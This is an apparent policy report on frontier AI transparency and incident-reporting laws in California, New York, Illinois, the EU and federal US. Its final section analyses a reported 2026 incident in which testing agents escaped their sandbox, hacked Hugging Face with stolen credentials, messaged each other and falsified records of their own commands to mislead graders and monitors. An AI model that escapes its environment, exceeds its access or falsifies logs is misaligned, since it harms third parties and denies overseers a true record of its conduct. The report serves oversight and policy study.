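Federal policy changed quickly in the same months. Trump called off the signing of the first version of the review order about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning. According to Lawfare, Sacks told him that some in the industry feared voluntary review could become a licensing system.

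Trump signed a voluntary version on 2 June, but companies soon faced something close to licensing. The government put export controls on two Anthropic models and pressed OpenAI to limit a launch to about 20 approved partners. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), executives called this worse than anything President Biden had proposed, and an industry association asked for "a formal process". Some companies were afraid to complain in case the government punished them.

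On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Musk and OpenAI's Brockman, signed an accord with Trump. They promised internal controls on their models, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Companies were already doing some of this or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

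Even a thorough auditor's report is not a disclosure to an overseer if it goes only to the company's board. That same week, California's governor was deciding on dozens of AI and privacy bills. WilmerHale describes two that he signed, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state framework for auditing AI and recognise independent organisations to carry out the audits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but wanted much more. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had argued that it was time to go "beyond transparency" and regulate AI models somewhat like aircraft, with compulsory outside tests and a government power to block releases. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and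 a slower pace of development. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wanted a federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas and rejected the idea that obeying it should protect a company from lawsuits.

The two developers therefore disagree about who should have final authority. Anthropic would let the government stop a release and let states add rules. OpenAI wanted neither in June, but by August Lehane was saying a national law should include some mechanism for a pause.

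### Why companies changed their positions

Critics suspect that companies accept disclosure because it costs less than liability or licensing. If so, companies should welcome disclosures that replace stronger rules and resist those that help someone sue. OpenAI's record fits this well until the middle of 2026. It fought SB 1047, later accepted the milder SB 53 and then proposed federal tests that could not stop a release. In December 2025 it also urged California legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Its representative pointed to the company's agreements with news organisations. Disclosing whether one novel was in the training data would reveal almost nothing useful to a competitor, but it could lead to an expensive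 lawsuit.

This explanation fits Anthropic less well in 2026, when it asked for a power to block its own products and for penalties tied to worldwide revenue. A sceptic can reply that none of this has become law, so Anthropic has risked little by asking for it. But the company had already called for third-party testing in March 2024, in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, before SB 1047 reached a final vote.

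Another theory is that established companies want rules that their rivals can't afford. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's August request could create a "moat" around OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI had written that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

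The proposals' thresholds are evidence against this theory. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Competitors above those thresholds, such as Google and Meta, can easily afford to comply. The theory is more convincing for another part of OpenAI's plan, which would ban federal agencies from using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. OpenAI's models would probably be evaluated before a small or foreign competitor's.

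OpenAI's explanation is that one set of rules is better than fifty. OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork drawn from about 1,000 state bills. Most state AI bills concern other subjects, such as chatbots for children or automated hiring, so the number is less alarming for frontier developers than it sounds. On catastrophic risk, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state and foreign rules often include the same measures, including a safety framework, its publication and a risk assessment. Still, the wish for uniformity explains why OpenAI would support an Illinois law with audits it had not needed to accept, and why it wants Congress to override the states afterwards. It does not explain why the company asked California in August for a duty that New York and Illinois did not have.

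The remaining possibility is that companies came to see the danger differently, which is the reason Amodei gives. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them, and disclosure was a way to gather evidence for better laws. In his view, Claude Mythos Preview settled the matter when it found thousands of serious software flaws in early 2026. OpenAI's August request also followed directly from an event. By then the company was already delaying its own work, having paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

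But OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in, and the company ignored them, according to a New York Times report cited by Duball. The request came only after the danger was public and Hugging Face had asked for disclosure. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies "can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that some of those now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

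Cost and uniformity explain most of what OpenAI did up to June 2026, and the break-in explains what it did in August. Anthropic's record is easier to explain by a steady belief in the danger, although the company became much more willing to accept binding rules once its own models provided evidence that they were needed. After June, all the frontier developers had a new reason to want written rules, because they had learned how the government might treat them without any.

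### Capture and transparency-washing

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the company's support for regulation had brought such accusations, and said it had tried to put prudence before profit. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but the thresholds better answer Sacks's concern about start-ups.

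Capture can also make rules too weak, and the evidence for this is stronger. Legislators narrowed SB 53 a few days before they passed it, and nobody would say who had taken part. Zuckerberg and Sacks helped stop a presidential order on the morning of its signing. Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026. These cases show that industry influence has prevented or narrowed duties at least as often as it has created them, though they don't prove that officials served the companies instead of the public.

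OpenAI's federal plan carries a related risk because it depends on test methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out in a review. Putting these in place could take years, and if Congress overrode state laws first, developers would have fewer duties than they do now. Anthropic would avoid this by letting Congress override state laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

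Transparency-washing, a different charge, means publishing documents that make a company look open without letting anyone check or change what it does. Safety frameworks are the obvious target because companies write their own. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. The paper assesses what 12 of them commit companies to do, using 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

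Audits do not fully solve this. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois law, said an auditor will check whether a company follows its framework. A company could do everything it promised and still release something dangerous.

Defenders can answer that even a weak public promise is better than a private good intention, because once a framework is published, staff can report breaches of it, competitors can be compared with it and legislators can see what is missing. Zuckerberg made a similar argument for the September accord, calling it "a start". The argument is good for SB 53, which makes it illegal to break a published framework. It is much weaker for the accord, since outsiders may never see the reports and nobody is responsible for acting on them.

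The government has been secretive too. In August the White House discussed its framework for evaluating new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to release it. The companies know what officials expect of them, but until Trump releases the framework, legislators and outside researchers can't judge whether those expectations are enough.

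### Which details are really trade secrets

Under US law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A fact does not qualify merely because it would embarrass the company or help someone sue. But much of what companies withhold does qualify, and some of it would be of little use to an overseer. For example, ITI was right that source code would not reveal why a system made a particular decision. The table sorts the main kinds of information by who could use them.

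| Information | Value to a competitor | Value to an overseer of catastrophic risk | Sensible audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods and the exact mixture of data | High, since it could copy them | Low, except to explain a surprising test result | Inspectors, when needed |
| Total computing power | Some, as a sign of cost and efficiency | Shows which models need most scrutiny | Government, or the public as a range |
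| Time, attempts and safeguards in a dangerous-capability test | Very low | High, since a weak test can miss a danger | Public |
| Date when staff began using a new model | Some, as a warning of a coming release | High, because risk begins then | Government |
| How much AI speeds up the company's own research | Considerable | High, as a sign of how fast risks may grow | Government |
| A model's break-in during a test | Very low, apart from technical details | High | Government at once, the public once the flaw is fixed |

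The disclosures in the third and last rows are the hardest for companies to defend as secrets. A rival gains almost nothing from learning that testers gave a model eight attempts, or that a model escaped from its test environment. The company may still want to hide such facts for other reasons, since they could alarm customers or lead to a lawsuit.

The date of first internal use is a closer case. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. That information would have interested competitors, but a government institute would have needed it, since it might have used those weeks to prepare for a model that could find flaws in every major operating system.

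Courts have also treated publication and confidential reporting differently. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because publication would have destroyed the value of the companies' recipes without compensation. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company had no claim to compensation for pesticide data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose them. A state that wants sensitive details about AI models faces less legal risk if it keeps them confidential, or at least tells developers in advance what it will publish.

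Companies already accept this division for some of their most valuable information. Anthropic proposes that developers describe their security publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. OpenAI would share its measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI development with CAISI, and have outside assessors check them. Protecting trade secrets is therefore rarely a reason to withhold information from everyone, though it is a reason to choose carefully who receives it.

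## The frontier AI transparency laws of 2025 and 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose some information to the public and other information only to a few officials. The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties and gives its regulator stronger powers. The US government has a voluntary arrangement under which officials can examine new models but the public learns almost nothing.

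### What SB 53 makes public

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 order. Most of its safety duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025)). Revenue is a rough guide to danger, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would be exempt from those duties, however capable its models.

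A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework has to address ten topics, among them:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that apply beyond them;
- how the company reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside evaluators;
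- how it protects unreleased models from theft;
- how it manages the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.

If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it, so a framework with very high thresholds would comply.

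When a frontier developer of any size releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report with seven facts: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A large developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. A system card that contains all this information counts as the report.

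The report is due only when a company releases the model to outside users. Giving a testing organisation access doesn't count as release, and neither does internal use. A company's staff could therefore use a new model for a year before the public learned anything about its risks.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not require them to show that version to anyone. The attorney general could demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need reason to suspect that something was wrong.

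### What only the state sees

Under SB 53, the most sensitive information goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can set another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. The developer carries out the assessment and writes the summary, and the law gives Cal OES no right to ask for the assessment itself.

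Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Only four kinds of event qualify:

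- "Unauthorized access to" a model's weights, the numbers that contain what it has learned, or changing or stealing them, if this "results in death or bodily injury". A developer whose best model has been stolen by a foreign government need not report the theft until someone is hurt.
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The law does not state how much harm, but the natural reading is harm above its threshold for catastrophic risk.
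- "Loss of control" of a model, again "causing death or bodily injury". If an agent ignored its instructions and damaged only computers, it would not count.
- A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be harmed, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Deceiving a customer or another company is not enough.

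Most of the list therefore covers only incidents that have already caused harm. The deception category is the only one that covers near misses, which aviation regulators collect because they reveal faults before anyone is killed. State officials said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not reach the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

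Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this clause.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. CalMatters (2025) reported that they planned a substantial rewrite. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026), a law firm's comparison of the three states, describes New York's definitions as now matching California's in substance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from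 another law firm, still lists New York's thresholds as 100 people harmed and $100 million in computing costs, which match the bill before the rewrite.

Illinois followed in early July 2026 with SB 315. It uses the same definitions and four kinds of incident as California's law, but sets shorter deadlines and adds an audit.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
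| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at immediate risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |
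| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

When the reporting period starts also matters. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and a company could spend weeks deciding whether it has discovered one. Illinois's 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. These differences matter only if the event is on the list of reportable incidents.

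MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had also wanted an audit requirement in the two earlier laws, but neither kept it. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have substantially complied with the law and to assess their internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

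The auditor has a right to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, take no notes and keep them confidential. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general also get only a redacted copy. An outsider will now read what the company has redacted, but officials will depend on the auditor to report any problem that a redaction hides.

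Good auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects that financial auditors will often lack knowledge of AI safety, and that safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence from the companies they would audit.

### California's verifiers, and whether SB 53 has changed

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on independent checks. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 lets the state recognise "independent verification organizations", which would assess the safety of AI systems and models. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

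The July version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for safety beyond what the law requires, according to the committee analysis *SB 813* (2026). The law as signed leaves the work to the Government Operations Agency, advised by working groups.

Neither law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. A company might still choose one for protection in court. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that an assessment under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues over harm from the company's AI. In the same session, California mandated outside checks for a consumer risk while leaving those for catastrophic risk optional. SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent audits of child safety,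 according to WilmerHale.

SB 53 itself had not been amended by late November 2026. On 18 September, after the legislature had finished for the year, Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked officials whether the state should amend its safety laws. It named four possible changes:

- independent verifiers working inside large developers' laboratories;
- outside verification of safety frameworks, release reports and risk assessments;
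- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would test regularly;
- a wider definition of critical safety incident that covers recent losses of control.

The order also set deadlines for the two new laws. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and start the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. According to Moses, auditors don't have to start registering until 2029, so few will register before then.

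The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they propose that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards, and that developers undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

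The governor who made these proposals leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A California bill normally takes effect in the January after it passes, so if the bill passed in 2027, the new duties would begin in 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to bring them into force sooner.

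### The EU's safety chapter and the AI Office

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, secure their models and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show the European Commission's AI Office that it complies in some other way.

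The safety chapter contains ten commitments. As in California, signatories write a safety framework, but they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention. Signatories give the AI Office the framework and, normally by the time a model goes on sale in Europe, a report that justifies the decision to release it.

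The model report contains more than American law requires, including any reports from outside evaluators and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official could read the samples to see how a model answered, which readers of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 could not do for its biological tests. Five samples will probably miss a rare failure, but because they are chosen at random, the company cannot show only flattering ones.

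The code sets signatories' deadlines for reporting incidents by type of harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A breach can include a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company, even if no one is injured, whereas under SB 53 officials would not learn of most such events.

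Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using an API or deeper technical access, including to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Act's fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover also apply to companies that refuse information or access. The maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

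The office is still small for this work. It had just over 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on research funding, innovation or other parts of the AI Act.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, criticises the EU's rules because they don't require an independent inquiry after an incident or make developers share the lessons with each other.

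### Federal access without public disclosure

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up the first federal review of frontier models, as Liu (2026) explains in an article for the Federation of American Scientists. Participation is voluntary. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Congress could make such reviews compulsory by law. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, appeared the same week as the order, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

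Early access lets officials test a model before the public has it, which no state law does. But the White House would not publish the framework for these reviews in August, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Some secrecy makes sense, because a description of the government's cyber tests might help a developer train a model to pass them, or help an attacker. Neither reason applies to a list of reviewed models, or to the number that officials asked companies to delay. Without these facts, Congress can't tell whether the reviews have found anything.

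An example shows how the timing of disclosure differs between the systems. A Californian developer finishes training a model on 1 March, gives it to its staff the same day and releases it on 1 June. If the developer plans to offer the model in Europe, the AI Office should already know about it, because the AI Act requires developers to notify the office within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ calculations. Cal OES gets a summary of any internal-use assessment on the schedule the developer has chosen. The federal government can start its tests on 2 May if the developer agrees, and everyone else has to wait until 1 June.

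The federal government has begun to ask for incident reports too. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted forms to a live government website during a test. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose such incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents, including those during training. The accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September is also voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes it as a path to self-regulation that leaves some questions open.

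SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident rules if the federal standard is at least as strict, but that standard does not have to require reports to California. If the state accepted such a standard and the federal government kept its findings secret, California officials would lose information they now have a right to receive. They could still treat a failure to meet the federal standard as a breach of state law, but they would be less likely to learn of the failure.

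### What is known about compliance

Large developers have published safety frameworks. Anthropic released a separate document for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. System cards for recent models contain the required risk summaries. Outsiders can confirm that these documents exist, but not that the companies follow them.

In the best-known allegation of a breach, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity. The group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI told Fortune it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had meant those safeguards for models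 that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe this one could do. The attorney general's office would not comment on whether it was investigating.

Both readings depend on a sentence that OpenAI wrote and can change, as long as it publishes the revision and gives a reason. The dispute still counts in the law's favour, because before 2026 the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise.

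Official statements reveal little about compliance. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, says that "not all developers" provide consistent and sufficient reporting. Legislators wrote that sentence into SB 53's findings in 2025 to explain why they needed the law, and the page repeats it word for word, so it is not an assessment of the law's first year.

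Newsom's statements are more informative about the law's limits. His September order referred to AI agents that had hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months, and in November his office counted "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from test environments. GovAI observes that the public learned about such incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the victims and government testers. Newsom would not have needed to ask for a wider definition if developers had already been required to report these incidents.

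GovAI recommends that reporting duties cover near misses and anything that happens during training, testing or internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which records developers must keep, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Such protection would address a real weakness, because a company that is unsure whether an event qualifies currently has little to gain from reporting it, and the report might help someone sue.

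In their November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence. Governments may write bad rules if they regulate too early or act too late if they wait, so the law requires companies to disclose how they manage risk while policymakers decide what else to require. The researchers leave several questions to officials, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be and which incident reports to look at first. They think California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

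In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The state's November recommendations differ by asking officials to set the standards. Bailey's point is a good reason not to write test scores or safeguards into a statute, which takes a year or more to amend. It is a weaker objection to a broader list of reportable incidents, since a model that breaks out of a test is worth knowing about whatever technology comes next.

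SB 53 fits the "trust" in the title of the Carnegie study, *Trust but Verify*, better than the "verify". It grants no power of inspection or right to test a model, and it requires no audit. ARI's 2025 complaint that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance was therefore accurate, and it still is.

### What state agencies can do with a report

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, and it may review those that members of the public submit through the same portal. SB 53 doesn't specify what happens after a review. The office cannot order a developer to fix a fault, hand over its logs or stop using a model, and only the attorney general can take a developer to court.

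Judging a report takes specialists. The portal belongs to the state's cybersecurity centre, whose staff can assess a stolen password more easily than a claim that a model has deceived its developer. Cal OES has begun to hire people with the right background, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study. Two other contributors to that study have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the state for the same small group of experts. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law. SB 53 has no such fee, so Cal OES must fund this work from the state budget, along with its work on other emergencies.

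The rules on sharing also limit the reports' use. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after giving serious weight to trade secrets and security. The list omits foreign bodies such as the UK's AISI, which could help interpret a report, and other developers, whose models might have the same fault. Airlines learn of defects that other airlines find in the same aircraft, but a developer may never learn that a rival's agent escaped through a flaw in software that both companies use.

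Summaries of internal-use risk have the narrowest audience. The clause that permits sharing does not mention them, and another clause requires Cal OES to restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know". The public records exemption also covers them. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about incidents, but the report need not include anything about internal use.

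When legislators consider Newsom's recommendations in 2027, they may therefore have a count of incidents under a definition that excludes most of the cases that worried him. They probably won't have the companies' own assessments of models that staff use before release, though those assessments are the best evidence on whether the state needs the power to shut such models down.

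## What each channel revealed about the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built on two OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. No human directed the attack, and no law clearly required OpenAI to report it. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators have all published accounts, so readers can check which kinds of disclosure informed overseers about what had happened and which could not have.

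### How the facts came out

The first news came from the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model the attacker had used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to one of their cybersecurity tests, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its investigation, which suggested both companies were investigating the same event. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

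More details came out over the following weeks. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. Hugging Face published a 23-page follow-up, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI hard to publish more. In August OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and released a technical report showing that its staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

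| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | When OpenAI told the public |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | August |
| 27 June | An alert that they traced to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | August |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of an internal server, which they took offline; tests resumed on 7 July | August |
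| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | 21 July, in general terms |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | 21 July |

OpenAI's first statement left out all the events in the first three rows. In it, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July alert, but another team had seen related behaviour eight weeks earlier. OpenAI did call those findings preliminary. In its technical report, OpenAI explained that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' messages were, and acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

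Two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on 10 August. The background paper from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's blog post on the breach. Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division at Cal OES, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said the state had learned of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from voluntary public disclosures.

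Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the state's portal had received any reports. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not answer yes or no. She said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, and thought OpenAI's promised report would probably help the state more than anything the law required.

### Testing the breach against the legal definition

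In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written soon after OpenAI's first statement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the state laws' shared definition of a critical safety incident to the breach. They ruled out the three categories that require actual harm, which leaves the category for a model that deceives its developer. To qualify, the breach must satisfy every element of that category.

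**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived the company by bypassing its restrictions and using stolen information, or might just have used every available means to solve the task. Much stronger evidence came in August, when METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described agents extensively researching how to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. All the cases they found were small trials and easy to spot.

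The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way. OpenAI could argue that fooling a grader is like cheating in an exam, and so was not an attempt to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. But safety staff read the same transcripts, so a false record would mislead them too.

**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The test was supposed to measure hacking inside a sealed environment. Arnold and Llerena considered this element arguably met because, as far as they could tell, OpenAI had not designed the test to make models deceive the company or attack anyone else. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exclusion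 covers only a test designed to produce the deception itself.

**In a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this element was the hardest to satisfy. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk somewhat. But a near miss can reveal a greater danger without causing much damage. Hundreds of agents had jointly attacked a company without being told to, and OpenAI itself wrote that their abilities "represent a critical shift in the security landscape".

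A reasonable official could therefore decide either way, and Snow's answer was firmer than the evidence justified. When Bauer-Kahan questioned him, she mentioned thresholds such as injury or death to 50 people and a billion dollars in damage, but neither she nor Snow brought up deception. METR's findings came out 16 days later. On 9 September, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, published a statement in which Cal OES did not change its position and said that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

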